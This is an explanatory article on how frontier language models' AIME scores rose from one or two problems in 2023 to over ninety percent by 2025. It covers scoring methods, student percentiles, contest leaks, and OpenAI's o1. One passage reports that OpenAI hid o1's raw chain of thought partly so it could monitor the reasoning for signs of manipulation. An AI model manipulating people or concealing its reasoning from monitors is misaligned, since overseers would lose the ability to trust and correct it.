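# Frontier language model scores on the AIME, 2023 to 2025

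## The exam, the students who sit it, and how a score is measured

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a contest for strong secondary-school students, most of them in the United States. Students have three hours for fifteen problems, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) has held the exam every year since 1983, and also runs the larger contests through which students qualify. From 2024 the AIME was also used as the standard mathematics test for large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT. In 2023 the best models solved one or two problems in fifteen, and by 2025 they solved more than ninety percent.

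The format suits machine testing because a program can mark the integer answers and guessing earns almost nothing. There are a thousand possible answers to each problem, so someone who guessed on all fifteen would expect to score 0.015 points. The exam also has new problems every year. Thousands of students sit it, so a model's result can be compared with theirs. The comparison requires some care, because a model's score is usually an average that no student could receive, and the students are an unusual group whose results shift from year to year.

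### Format and difficulty

Art of Problem Solving's *2025 AIME I Problems*, a page on the wiki of a company that teaches contest mathematics, reproduces the problems and rules of one recent exam. Each correct answer earns one point, with no partial credit and no penalty for wrong answers. Students may use scratch paper, a ruler and a compass, but not a calculator or computer. The problems draw on algebra, geometry, trigonometry, number theory, probability and combinatorics (counting arrangements), and many need ideas that ordinary high-school courses leave out.

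The AIME had two papers in most years from 2000 to 2026. AIME I is the main sitting, and AIME II is the alternate for students who cannot attend the first. The MAA disqualifies anyone who takes both. In 2025 the dates were 6 and 12 February, according to MAA's *2024-25 AIME Thresholds Are Available* (2025). People who test models usually combine the two papers into one set of thirty problems, as UK Government BEIS's *AIME 2026* does for the latest year. A model test called "AIME 2025" therefore includes both of that year's papers, twice as many problems as any student faced.

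The problems generally get harder from the first to the fifteenth. The first problem on the 2025 AIME I is to find the sum of all bases $b$ greater than 9 in which the number written "17" divides the number written "97".

In base $b$ the digits "17" stand for $b+7$ and the digits "97" for $9b+7$. The solution in Art of Problem Solving's *2025 AIME I Problems/Problem 1* rewrites the larger number as nine copies of the smaller one, less 56:

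$$\frac{9b+7}{b+7} = 9 - \frac{56}{b+7}$$

The left side is a whole number exactly when $b+7$ divides 56. Since $b$ is greater than 9, $b+7$ is greater than 16, and the only divisors of 56 that large are 28 and 56. They give $b=21$ and $b=49$, so the answer is $21+49=70$. As a check, "17" in base 21 is 28 and "97" is 196, which is seven times 28. Someone who knows what a base is and sees the one rearrangement can solve the problem in a few lines.

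By the middle of the paper, the problems need longer chains of steps. In Problem 10, the student has to count the ways to fill a grid of 3 rows and 9 columns by the rules for the top three rows of a Sudoku. Problem 15, the last, is stated almost as briefly as the first. The student has to count the ordered triples $(a, b, c)$ of positive whole numbers, none larger than $3^6 = 729$, for which $a^3+b^3+c^3$ is a multiple of $3^7 = 2{,}187$, and then give the remainder when that count is divided by 1,000.

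There are about 387 million triples, so a student without a computer has to find structure in them. The solution in *2025 AIME I Problem 15* (LIVE by Po-Shen Loh) starts from the fact that the cube of a number not divisible by 3 is one above or one below a multiple of 9. The cube of a multiple of 3 is a multiple of 9. The cubes of three numbers can therefore sum to a multiple of 9 only if all three numbers are multiples of 3 or exactly one is.

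In the first case, exactly one of the three numbers is a multiple of 3. There are 3 choices for which number it is, 243 values it can take, and 486 values for one of the other two. The last number then has exactly one possible value, which needs a separate proof. This case gives $3 \times 243 \times 486 = 354{,}294$ triples. In the second case, all three numbers are multiples of 3, and dividing out the common factor of 27 leaves the same problem with smaller powers of 3. Repeating the argument gives 531,441 triples. The total is 885,735, and the answer is 735.

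Markers see only the answer, 735, so a false argument that reaches it earns the full point. Art of Problem Solving's *2025 AIME I Problems/Problem 15* includes one such solution. It treats the sums as if they fell evenly across all possible remainders, which would make one triple in 2,187 work, or 177,147 in all. According to a note beneath the solution, the contributor got the argument from ChatGPT soon after the exam. Another user ran a simple program and found the count too small by a factor of five, and the contributor then multiplied by five without giving a reason. The ban on computers also matters a lot, because a few lines of code can solve the hardest problem on the paper. Letting a model run code therefore makes the AIME a different test.

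### Who qualifies

Students must qualify to take the AIME. Most do so through the AMC 10 or the AMC 12, multiple-choice contests that the MAA holds each November for students up to grade 10 and grade 12, respectively. Each contest has 25 questions and lasts 75 minutes. A correct answer is worth 6 points and a blank 1.5, so a perfect score is 150. A smaller number of students qualify through the USA Mathematical Talent Search, a free contest in which entrants write proofs.

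The MAA promises invitations to the AIME to at least the top 2.5% of scorers on the AMC 10 and at least the top 5% on the AMC 12. In recent years it has invited more, roughly the top 6–8% on the AMC 10 and the top 13–15% on the AMC 12. Some descriptions of the AIME as a test for models still use the older, stricter figure. For example, Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, describes AIME students as the top 5% on the AMC 12, which makes the human comparison sound somewhat more demanding than it is.

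Areteem's *AIME Cutoffs and AMC 10/12 Awards*, a page from a company that sells contest preparation, lists the qualifying scores for the 2026 AIME as 96 and 100.5 points on the two AMC 12 papers, and 105 and 99 on the two AMC 10 papers. A student who answered all 25 questions on the first AMC 12 paper needed 16 correct answers to qualify.

These percentages count only students who enter a mathematics contest, and those students already differ from their classmates. A model that matches the median AIME qualifier has therefore matched a teenager who is far better at this kind of problem than the median person, or even the median college-bound student, though no AIME statistic measures the gap.

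Many students who beat most of the field on the AMC solve almost no problems on the AIME. MAA's *2010 Composite AIME / AMC Matrix for All Participants* compares the two scores for 6,528 students. The largest group, 868 students, had an AMC score of 88.5, the lowest in the table. Of these, 258 solved one AIME problem or none, and 54 solved seven or more. Among the 104 students with an AMC score of 132, 71 solved seven or more. Nine students had a perfect AMC score of 150, and their AIME scores ranged from 2 to 13 out of 15. The matrix mixes AMC 10 and AMC 12 scores, which are not equally hard to earn, so it somewhat understates the link between the contests.

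### What students score

The typical qualifier solves between a quarter and two-fifths of the paper.

| Paper | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 AIME I | 4.28 | 4 |
| 2023 AIME II | 4.40 | 4 |
| 2024 AIME I | 5.89 | 5 |
| 2024 AIME II | 5.45 | 5 |
| 2025 AIME I | 6.16 | 6 |
| 2025 AIME II | 6.24 | 6 |
| 2026 AIME I | 6.26 | 6 |
| 2026 AIME II | 6.55 | 6 |

There is less evidence on the upper end of recent student scores. Pengi AI's *Math Competition Performance 2022-2023 Roundup* (2022) puts the 2023 cut-offs at 6 for the top 25% of students, 11 for the top 2.5% and 13 for the top 1%. The page is a tutoring company's repost of another company's article, and it is dated a year before the exam it describes. Its mean of 4.28 and median of 4 match the 2023 AIME I, which is some reason to trust the rest. An 84.4% mark for the top 1% in 2025, or 12.7 of 15 problems, is close to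 the 2023 figure.

Converting a score into an accurate percentile requires the number of students at every score from 0 to 15. MAA's *2010 AIME I* lists these counts for both of that year's papers. The 3,618 students who took AIME I had a mean score of 4.12. There were 316 students who scored 0 and 468 who scored 1, so 784 students, or 21.7%, solved at most one problem. Another 171 students, or 4.7%, scored 11 or more. Fourteen students scored 14 or 15, including three with full marks.

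The first two percentage columns in the table below are for 2010 and come from dividing the number of students at or above a given score by the total number of students. The last column gives the approximate cut-offs for 2023.

| Score | Percent correct | At or above, 2010 AIME I | At or above, 2010 AIME II | At or above, 2023 (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13% | 78.3% | 92.3% | |
| 4 | 27% | 49.6% | 76.3% | 50% |
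| 6 | 40% | 28.1% | 53.5% | 25% |
| 8 | 53% | 15.3% | 30.5% | |
| 10 | 67% | 7.5% | 13.1% | |
| 11 | 73% | 4.7% | 8.1% | 2.5% |
| 12 | 80% | 2.6% | 3.9% | |
| 13 | 87% | 1.1% | 2.0% | 1% |
| 14 | 93% | 0.4% | 0.4% | |
| 15 | 100% | 0.1% | 0.1% | |

So many students share each score in the middle of the range that a single score covers a wide band of percentiles. On the 2010 AIME I, 435 students scored exactly 4. Just over 50% of the field scored lower and just under 38% scored higher, so a score of 4 covers about the 50th to the 62nd percentile. Few students share each score near the top, where one more problem moves a student from the top 2.6% to the top 1.1%.

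A percentile from one exam does not carry over to another. In 2010, six correct answers put a student in the top 28% on AIME I, but more than half the students who took AIME II did at least that well. Either AIME II was easier or stronger students took it, and the tables don't show which. Similarly, six points was a top-quarter score in 2023 but an average one in 2025.

The students who take the exam change over time, as do the problems. In the 1990s fewer than 2,000 students usually qualified each year, less than a third of the number in 2010, so a student near the middle of that group had passed a harder selection. Testing conditions have also changed. Both papers were online in 2021, and in-person sittings did not fully return until 2023.

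The score a model needs to be "better than most qualifiers" therefore varies by year. In 2023, a model needed about 27% to match the median student and about 87% to reach the top one percent. In 2025, it needed 40% and about 84%. A model's score should be compared with the scores of students who sat the exam in the same year. The two papers had the same median in each year from 2023 to 2026, so combining them in one test set does little to distort a comparison with the typical student.

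A student or model that scores fifteen out of fifteen, the maximum, might have been able to solve much harder problems or might have reached its limit on the last one, and the score doesn't show which. This hardly matters for students, since so few get full marks, but it began to matter for models once they regularly scored above ninety percent.

### From the AIME to the olympiad

The American system uses the AIME to choose students for the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) and, for younger students, the USA Junior Mathematical Olympiad (USAJMO). Unlike the AIME, these contests require essays and proofs. The MAA describes each as six problems over two days and nine hours. The best performers go on to a summer training programme and then to selection tests for the US team at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

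Up to 2025, selection for the USAMO used an index: the student's AMC 12 score plus ten times the AIME score. The minimum depended on which AMC paper and which AIME the student had taken. For the AMC 12A with the AIME I, Areteem's *USAMO and USAJMO Qualification Cutoffs* gives a 2025 minimum of 237. Consider a student with 127.5 on the AMC 12A. The AIME has to supply the remaining 109.5 points, which is 10.95 problems, so the student needs 11:

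$$127.5 + 10 \times 11 = 237.5 \geq 237$$

With 10 correct answers, the index would be 227.5, well below the cutoff. A student with a perfect 150 on the AMC would have needed 9 correct answers on the AIME, and a student with 105 would have needed 14.

No single AIME score qualifies a student for the USAMO, because the score needed depends on the student's AMC result and changes from year to year. A student with 120 on the AMC 12A who took the AIME I needed 11 correct answers in 2022 and 2023, 13 in 2024 and 12 in 2025. A language model normally has no AMC score, so any claim that its AIME result would "qualify for the USAMO" assumes one.

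For 2026 the MAA doubled the weight of the AIME to twenty points a problem and published no cut-offs. Instead, the MAA's *2026 USAMO and USAJMO Invitations Determined* (2026) reports that the invited students were about the top 11% of all participants. An earlier MAA notice put the number of places at about 600. Together, these figures suggest that around 5,500 students sat the AIME that year and that the top one percent was about 55 students.

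### Leaks and the move to testing centres

All these comparisons assume that students first saw the problems in the exam room. Since 2023 there has been reason to doubt this, at least for some students. *Allegations of cheating cast doubt on the integrity of elite academic olympiads* (El Estoque, 2026), an article in a student newspaper, reports that the 2023 AMC papers leaked online and that thousands of students shared them before the test. *In a Top Math Contest, the Cheaters Are Winning* (Javeri, 2026) reports that by the autumn of 2025 sellers were openly offering copies of upcoming AMC exams on Chinese sites such as RedNote and WeChat, and on Discord and Reddit.

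The statistical evidence is an unusually large number of perfect scores. The Saratoga Falcon, another student paper, reports around 300 perfect scores on the 2025 AMC 12A, compared with about 50 in a normal year, with the rest of the distribution roughly unchanged. Tatler's *Losing Meaning* gives a figure of more than 250. The two AMC 12 exams in 2020 produced 18 in total. The top 1% award on the 2025 AMC 12A required a perfect score. A student who campaigns for tighter security told El Estoque that the mean, the median and the middle of the curve had barely changed between 2018 and 2023, and that the suspicious part was the top end: "It isn't definitive evidence, but it's still very suspicious."

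Nearly all of this concerns the AMC, and it would be a mistake to assume it all applies to the AIME. The closest thing to a suspicion about AIME scores comes from Manish Mishra, co-founder of a mathematics school in Cupertino, who asked in the same article how someone could score 150 on the AMC 12 and 12 or 13 on the AIME and then get zero on the olympiad. Mishra named no actual case. AMC leaks do affect the AIME indirectly, because students who cheat to qualify raise the qualifying score and displace others.

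The rise in the AIME median from 4 in 2023 to 6 in 2025 is weak evidence of cheating, because scores vary by that much from paper to paper. Medians of 6 also occurred before the 2023 leak, on the 2015 AIME II, the 2016 AIME I and all four papers of 2019 and 2020, and the highest mean of the past dozen years, 6.63, was on the 2015 AIME II. Cheating could have a larger effect on the cut-off for the top one percent. If that group is about 55 students, a few dozen who had seen the problems beforehand could raise the cut-off by a point, which would make models look slightly worse against honest students than they really were.

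The MAA responded by shortening the window for taking the olympiads in 2024 and, according to an email that El Estoque cites, using staff and artificial intelligence to look for anomalous scores. On its website, the MAA lists stronger digital security, shorter release windows and closer vetting of test sites. For the 2026 olympiads, it required students for the first time to come to one of 29 official sites.

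In August 2026 it went further and announced a new format for the 2027 AIME, saying this was needed to protect the integrity of the competition. Students, who must be at least 13, will sit the exam at Pearson testing centres within a two-day window. The fee will be $85, with financial aid available. The three-hour exam will be split into two 90-minute halves, with eight problems in the first and seven in the second, and there will be no AIME II. AMC scores will still decide who gets into the AIME, but they will no longer count towards qualifying for the olympiads.

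Human scores from 2027 should be more trustworthy as a result, but harder to compare with earlier ones, because a student who finishes the first half early will presumably have less freedom to spend the time saved on problem 15. There will also be one paper a year instead of two, so model testers will get fifteen new problems each year instead of thirty.

### How a model's score comes about

A student sits the exam once and gets a whole number from 0 to 15. Testers can give it to a model as many times as they can afford, and because language models generally pick each word with some randomness, the model may answer the same problem correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Testers have to decide how to count the different answers, and their choice can change the score a great deal.

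The usual measure is pass@1, the share of problems a model gets right with one answer per problem. To steady the figure, testers commonly run the whole set several times and average. If a model attempts each of thirty problems $n$ times and gets problem $i$ right $c_i$ times, then

$$\text{pass@1} = \frac{1}{30}\sum_{i=1}^{30}\frac{c_i}{n}$$

A problem that the model solves in five of eight runs adds 0.625 of a problem to the total. Pass@1 is the average over these runs, and it represents the expected score of a single run.

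A majority vote, which papers often label cons@64 when there are 64 attempts, counts only the model's most frequent answer to each problem. Suppose the right answer appears in 24 of 64 attempts and no wrong answer appears more than ten times. Pass@1 gives the model 0.375 of a point, and the majority vote gives it a full point. If one wrong answer had appeared 30 times, the vote would give nothing. Voting therefore helps a model whose mistakes are scattered, but not one that keeps making the same mistake. On the AIME, where a careless slip can lead to any of a thousand integers, scattered errors are common enough that the majority-vote score is usually higher than pass@1.

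An even looser standard counts a problem as solved if any one of several attempts succeeds, which helps separate what a model can do from what it does reliably. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, applied this standard in *Math Competitions* to a set of contest problems that includes the AIME. On the difficulty levels just above those that public models had mastered, OpenAI's GPT-5 answered more than 67% of problems correctly, but it solved every problem at least once in four tries. Epoch attributed the remaining gap to reliability. Students aren't scored this way, because the exam accepts one answer per problem and nobody tells them which of four attempts was right.

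Scores on these measures depend partly on test-time compute, the computation a model uses to answer a question, as opposed to the computation used to train it. The two main ways to use more of it are to write a longer chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning before the final answer, and to make more attempts and vote among them. A vote over 64 attempts takes about 64 times as much computation as one attempt of the same length. Students all have the same three-hour limit, but models have no fixed equivalent, so two results on the same thirty problems may come from very different amounts of computation. A score is therefore hard to interpret unless it is reported with its method (single attempt or vote, long or short reasoning, with or without code).

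A model's percentage can be multiplied by fifteen and compared with students' scores, but the comparison is imperfect because the model's score can be an average over many attempts. Suppose a model always solves ten of the fifteen problems, solves three others half the time, and never solves the last two. Its average is 11.5, or 77%, which no student can score. In a single sitting, it would have a one in eight chance each of scoring 10 or 13, and a three in eight chance each of scoring 11 or 12. By the 2023 cut-offs, a 13 is in the top one percent and a 10 is outside the top 2.5%. A student has only one attempt, with nerves and a time limit, and might also have scored higher or lower on another day.

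Averaging over many runs removes this kind of luck, but the score still depends on which problems the committee happened to set. On a thirty-problem set, each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. A model that would solve 80% of AIME problems in the long run could easily score as much as seven points higher or lower on one year's set, however many times the testers ran it. Differences of a few points between two models on one AIME therefore mean little. But an improvement from solving one or two of fifteen problems to solving thirteen or fourteen is far too large to be explained by the choice of problems.

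## 2023 to mid-2024: GPT-4-class models solve one or two problems in fifteen

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, then the strongest language model available to the public, along with its scores on more than thirty exams written for people. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it scored around the 90th percentile on a simulated bar exam and the 89th on the mathematics section of the SAT, the US college admission test. The AIME was not one of the exams. The closest were its two main qualifying contests, the 2022 AMC 10 and AMC 12, and GPT-4 did much worse on both.

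| Contest (out of 150) | GPT-4 | GPT-4 without images | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 10 | 30 (6th–12th percentile) | 36 (10th–19th) | 36 (10th–19th) |
| AMC 12 | 60 (45th–66th percentile) | 48 (19th–40th) | 30 (4th–8th) |

The percentiles are wide ranges because the 2022 score distributions had not yet been released. OpenAI looked up each score in two distributions from November 2021 and reported the lowest and highest percentiles it found.

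AMC questions have five options, so someone who guesses on all 25 expects five correct answers and 30 points, which is GPT-4's score on the AMC 10. A blank paper would have earned 37.5. The 60 points on the AMC 12 correspond to ten correct answers with no blanks, and some of those were probably lucky. A contestant who knew six answers and guessed the other nineteen would expect about the same total. In the table, images seem to help on one contest and hurt on the other, but each difference amounts to one or two questions and is probably noise.

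GPT-4's AMC 12 score was too low to qualify a student for the AIME. Areteem lists the 2022 cut-offs as 85.5 and 81 on the two AMC 12 papers, so GPT-4 would have needed at least four more correct answers.

### The first AIME scores

The earliest AIME results for this generation of models are on the 2024 exam. *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives scores for three general-purpose models to compare with Alibaba's own mathematical models. OpenAI's post introducing o1, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), adds results for GPT-4o.

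| Model | Developer | AIME 2024 | Out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | 1 of 30 | 0.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 2 of 30 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | 2 of 30 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o, pass@1 | OpenAI | 9.3% | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o, majority vote of 64 | OpenAI | 13.4% | 2.0 |

The first three models' scores differ by at most one correct answer, too little to rank them. GPT-4 itself has no score here, but it would probably not have done much better in 2023 than its successor, GPT-4 Turbo.

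The main text of OpenAI's post gives GPT-4o's average as 12%, or 1.8 problems out of 15, which matches neither figure in the appendix. OpenAI does not explain the difference. A single run can't score 12%, since that would mean 3.6 correct answers out of 30, so the figure is presumably an average from a different set of runs or a different version of the model. The gap between 9.3% and 12% is less than half a problem per paper and does not affect the comparison with students.

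The median qualifier solved five problems on each of the 2024 papers. In 2010, students who scored 1 on AIME I ranked between roughly the 9th and 22nd percentiles, while fewer than 8% of students scored 0 or 1 on AIME II. The 2024 medians fall between those of the two 2010 papers, so a model that solved one problem in fifteen would probably have ranked in the bottom fifth of qualifiers. GPT-4o's majority vote solved two problems, three fewer than the median qualifier.

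Some of these models came out after the exam, so their developers could in principle have trained on it. But contamination can't have raised scores this low by much, and GPT-4o later got a similar 11.7% on AIME 2025.

Scores on other tests were also fairly flat in this period. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, the original GPT-4 scores 126.2, Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) 126.5 and the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo 127.6. The error ranges of all three overlap, so the index shows no clear progress at the frontier over those thirteen months.

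### Why the AIME replaced GSM8K and MATH

Before 2024, developers mostly measured mathematical ability with GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a set of high-school contest problems with free-form answers. GPT-4 already scored 92% on GSM8K in March 2023, although OpenAI had included part of the benchmark's training set in GPT-4's training data and advised readers to take this into account. In September 2024, Yang and colleagues reported scores of 92.9% for GPT-4o, 95.9% for their own 72-billion-parameter model, and 95.2% for a model a tenth of that size. With scores this close between models of such different sizes, GSM8K was of little use for determining which model was best.

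Models had more room to improve on MATH. OpenAI reported 60.3% for GPT-4o, while Yang and colleagues measured 81.1% for the August 2024 version. Differences in model version and test set-up may explain this large gap. But o1 scored 94.8%, and OpenAI said it turned to the AIME because recent models scored so highly on both benchmarks. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) also describe both as largely saturated.

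The AIME was much harder than MATH. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 60.3% on MATH and 9.3% on the AIME. Epoch AI also rates the problems in *OTIS Mock AIME 2024-2025*, a test built from imitation AIME papers written by olympiad students, as harder than the top difficulty level of MATH.

Old benchmarks also leak into training data, both as exact copies and as close variants. Yang and colleagues found a MATH training problem that asks for the remainder when 1 + 2 + ... + 10 is divided by 8, and a test problem that asks for the remainder when the same sum is divided by 9. Developers may legitimately train on the first problem, and a model that has learned it has learned most of what it needs to solve the second. A contest with new problems every year offers a way to avoid this, if testers use the latest exam.

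### What forecasters expected

Forecasters had expected much slower progress on MATH. In August 2021, when the best model scored 6.9%, professional forecasters in a contest on the platform Hypermind predicted that the record would be 12.7% at the end of June 2022 and about 52% at the end of June 2025. On 30 June 2022, Google published a result of 50.3%. Another group of forecasters, hired for their track record, had put the chance of a score that high by 2026 at only about one in four.

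Later forecasts were generally better. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with strong general track records at first gave about a 5% chance that the record in 2024 would exceed 55%. It reached 69.6% by June 2023. The AI experts in the same tournament settled on a median forecast of 80% for 2024. The organiser of the Hypermind contest slightly overestimated the 2023 result in a personal forecast made in July 2022.

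All these forecasts were about MATH, so they are only indirect evidence of what people expected on the AIME. A clarification from early 2022 ruled out calculators for one question about MATH on Metaculus, another forecasting platform. This rule mattered because GPT-4 with a code interpreter reached 84.3% on MATH in August 2023.

### How a long solution goes wrong

A language model writes a solution one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. If the third line contains a sign error, the lines after it build on that error. Unless the model later corrects the mistake, the final answer will almost certainly be wrong.

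Small error rates therefore add up quickly. Suppose a solution takes twenty steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all twenty are right is

$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$$

or 12%, close to what GPT-4o scored. With 95% reliability per step the chance rises to 36%, and with 99% to 82%. To solve half of all twenty-step problems, the model would need about 96.6% per step.

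The match with GPT-4o's score is a coincidence of the numbers chosen, and the assumption that errors are independent is weak. Errors cluster because a model may handle every step of a familiar problem but be unable to start an unfamiliar one. A model that was 99% reliable per step on half the problems and 81% on the other half would still average 90%, but it would solve about 42% of the problems. The formula also leaves out correction. A model that made mistakes in 10% of steps but caught and fixed half of them would be effectively 95% reliable per step, which would raise its success rate from 12% to 36%.

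Simple slips adding up over many steps can't be the whole explanation either. GPT-4 got 92% on GSM8K. If those problems took five steps each, a twenty-step problem with equally easy steps would be like four of them in a row, and GPT-4 should have solved about 72% of such problems ($0.92^4$). AIME scores were far lower, so the individual steps must also have been harder. Many of them require finding an idea, like the rearrangement in the first problem of the 2025 AIME I, and a model that doesn't find it will fail even if it makes no arithmetic mistakes.

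*An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (2023) found that on school-level word problems, the accuracy of GPT-3.5 Turbo, Google's Gemini Pro and the open model Mixtral fell as the worked solutions got longer. GPT-4 Turbo held up well even on long ones. Longer solutions usually belong to harder questions, so length alone may not have caused the weaker models' decline. GPT-4 Turbo could evidently carry out a long chain of easy steps, yet it solved only one AIME problem in thirty.

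The models also had little space to work through a problem. OpenAI's sample prompt for multiple-choice exams caps each explanation at 512 tokens, perhaps 400 words, and OpenAI reran the AMC tests after finding a bug that cut responses short. A few hundred words is enough for a clean solution to an easy AIME problem, but not for trying one approach, dropping it and starting again, which is how most students spend their three hours. OpenAI also acknowledged that GPT-4 could be confidently wrong and that it did not double-check its work where a mistake was likely.

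The models' answers varied considerably from one attempt to the next. In *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave models the same problems many times. GPT-4o solved 44.8% of a set of recent contest and examination problems when it always chose its most likely next token, but it could be expected to solve only 22.2% on all of sixteen attempts. On a set of AIME 2024 problems, the general models without reasoning training scored between 11% and 22% in single attempts, and between 2% and 8% when all sixteen attempts had to be right. Increasing one model's size from 32 to 72 billion parameters raised its single-attempt score only from 11.1% to 13.3%. Liu and colleagues attribute the steadier results of o1-like models partly to backtracking and self-reflection.

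Finally, the models could not benefit from guessing as they could on the AMC, where a wrong argument still has about a one in five chance of earning credit.

### What code, voting and special training added

Before reasoning models arrived, developers could sometimes raise these scores by training a model on mathematics or by sampling many answers and selecting one. Asking for a step-by-step solution was not enough, since the three general models that solved one or two problems in thirty were already writing out their reasoning. Yang and colleagues list a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro specialised for mathematics at 7 of 30, or 8 when a scoring system picked the best of 256 attempts. NuminaMath-72B, another specialised model, solved only 1 of 30, or 3 with a majority vote.

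The best documented case is Qwen2.5-Math, which Yang and colleagues published in the same month that OpenAI announced o1. They first trained their models on more than a trillion tokens of mathematical text, some of it written by an earlier model, and then on about 2.5 million worked solutions. Next they trained a separate reward model to score solutions, using correct and incorrect attempts at some 618,000 problems. The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes high-scoring solutions more likely. For this stage they kept only problems that earlier versions had solved in two to five of eight attempts, which excluded those that were too hard or too easy. The worked examples were limited to 4,096 tokens, so the models did not learn to write very long solutions as later reasoning models did.

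| AIME 2024, correct out of 30 | One attempt | Majority vote of 64 | Reward model picks from 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72B model, text only | 9 | 9 | 13 |
| 72B model, with Python | 12 | 14 | 18 |
| 7B model, with Python | 6 | 13 | 21 |

The specialised 72B model answered nine problems correctly, or 4.5 per paper, just short of the median qualifier in 2024. It did so without the method behind o1, while the general models that most people used were far behind. With Python, the 72B model's total rose from nine to 12.

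The largest gains came from choosing among attempts. Using Python, the 7B model solved 6 of the thirty problems in one attempt, and 21 when a reward model chose among 64 attempts, equivalent to 10.5 on a 15-problem exam. Oddly, the smaller model beat the larger one here by three problems. That difference may be luck with so few problems, but the jump from 6 to 21 is too big to be.

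## September 2024: OpenAI's o1 overtakes most qualifiers

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. People now call such models reasoning models. GPT-4o had averaged between one and two correct answers out of fifteen on AIME 2024. OpenAI reported that o1 averaged eleven with one attempt per problem, and more with other methods.

| Model and method | AIME 2024 | Out of 15 |
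|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, pass@1 | 44.6% | 6.7 |
| o1-preview, majority vote of 64 | 56.7% | 8.5 |
| o1, pass@1 | 74.4% | 11.1 |
| o1, majority vote of 64 | 83.3% | 12.5 |
| o1, 1,000 attempts ranked by a learned scorer | 93% | 13.9 |

The two scores from voting correspond to 17 and 25 correct answers out of thirty. The last score must be about 28 out of thirty, which would be 14 on a fifteen-problem exam, so OpenAI's 13.9 probably comes from converting a rounded percentage.

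OpenAI had not yet released o1 itself to the public, only o1-preview, an early version, and o1-mini, a smaller and cheaper model. o1-preview scored 6.7 out of 15, ahead of the median qualifier, who solved five problems on each of the 2024 papers. In 2010, a score of 7 put a student in the top 21% on AIME I and the top 42% on AIME II. Jason Wei of OpenAI wrote that o1-mini scored above 60%, or more than nine problems, and called this the most surprising research result of the past year (quoted in Willison, 2024).

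### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI attributed the improvement to large-scale reinforcement learning on the chain of thought. It reported that o1 had learned to recognise and correct its mistakes, to break hard steps into simpler ones, and to try another approach when the current one wasn't working.

*OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability*, a journalist's article in the newsletter Understanding AI, explained why ordinary training doesn't teach models to recover well from mistakes. Language models first learn by imitating text, and an expert's text rarely contains a mistake followed by a recovery. In 2009 the computer scientist Stéphane Ross tried to train a network to play a racing game by imitating Ross's driving. Ross mostly kept the car near the middle of the track, so the network never saw how to get back from the edge. Once the network let the car drift, the car tended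 to drift further and leave the road.

Imitation also trains a model to match details that don't matter, such as wording. If the training text contains "2+2=4", a model that writes "two and two make four" gets the same penalty as one that writes "2+2=5". Reinforcement learning rewards a response for reaching the right answer, however the model words it. This suits contest mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

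OpenAI also published two charts of o1's pass@1 accuracy on the AIME. One plots accuracy against the compute used in reinforcement learning, and the other against test-time compute. Accuracy rises smoothly in both, but the compute axes are logarithmic. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), from an organisation that runs a benchmark of visual puzzles, describes the test-time relationship as log-linear. In symbols,

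$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b\log_{10} C$$

where $C$ is the compute used to answer and $a$ and $b$ are constants. Every tenfold increase in compute adds the same $b$ percentage points. If $b$ were 20, for example, a model that scored 40% would need ten times the compute to reach 60% and a hundred times to reach 80%. The trend has to flatten at some point, because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

Since both charts show pass@1, the additional test-time compute went into longer reasoning for each answer rather than voting. OpenAI ran o1 at its maximum test-time compute unless it specified otherwise, so the 74.4% presumably comes from the high end of the compute range.

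ARC Prize pointed out that brute-force searches produce similar curves. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had found such a curve on ARC Prize's puzzles by having GPT-4o write up to 2,048 programs for each puzzle and testing them on the worked examples. ARC Prize also argued that no single score objectively describes a model that can use a variable amount of compute.

### What OpenAI withheld

OpenAI did not explain how its reinforcement learning algorithm worked, what problems it used for training, or how it built the scorer behind the 93% result. ARC Prize noted that the announcement contained no efficiency numbers, and that OpenAI had fixed the amount of thinking in the released models without telling developers the setting. Outsiders could therefore see that more compute helped, but could not work out how much compute a given score required.

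OpenAI also hid the chain of thought and showed ChatGPT users a summary that the model wrote. One reason was safety. OpenAI wanted the option of monitoring the raw reasoning for signs of, for example, manipulation, which would work only if the model could express its thoughts freely. OpenAI therefore could not train the reasoning to follow its content policies, and it did not want to show users the unfiltered result. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage, and acknowledged that the decision had disadvantages. For the AIME, one disadvantage was that nobody outside OpenAI could read how o1 had reached its answers.

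The announcement described no check for contamination either. According to MAA's *Competition Updates*, students sat the two AIME 2024 papers on 1 and 7 February 2024, seven months before OpenAI published o1's results. But o1 later scored 81.7% on AIME 2025, an exam that did not exist when OpenAI released the model, so contamination can't account for most of the gain.

### Why voting helps, and when it doesn't

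A majority vote among 64 attempts raised o1's score by about nine points and o1-preview's by twelve. Voting helps most when a model's wrong answers vary from one attempt to the next.

Suppose a model gets a problem right in 40% of attempts and gives each of twelve wrong answers in 5%. In 64 attempts, the right answer will appear about 26 times and each wrong answer about three times. The chance that any wrong answer ties with or beats the right one is less than one in ten thousand. The model therefore scores 0.4 of a point on this problem under pass@1 and almost exactly one point under the vote.

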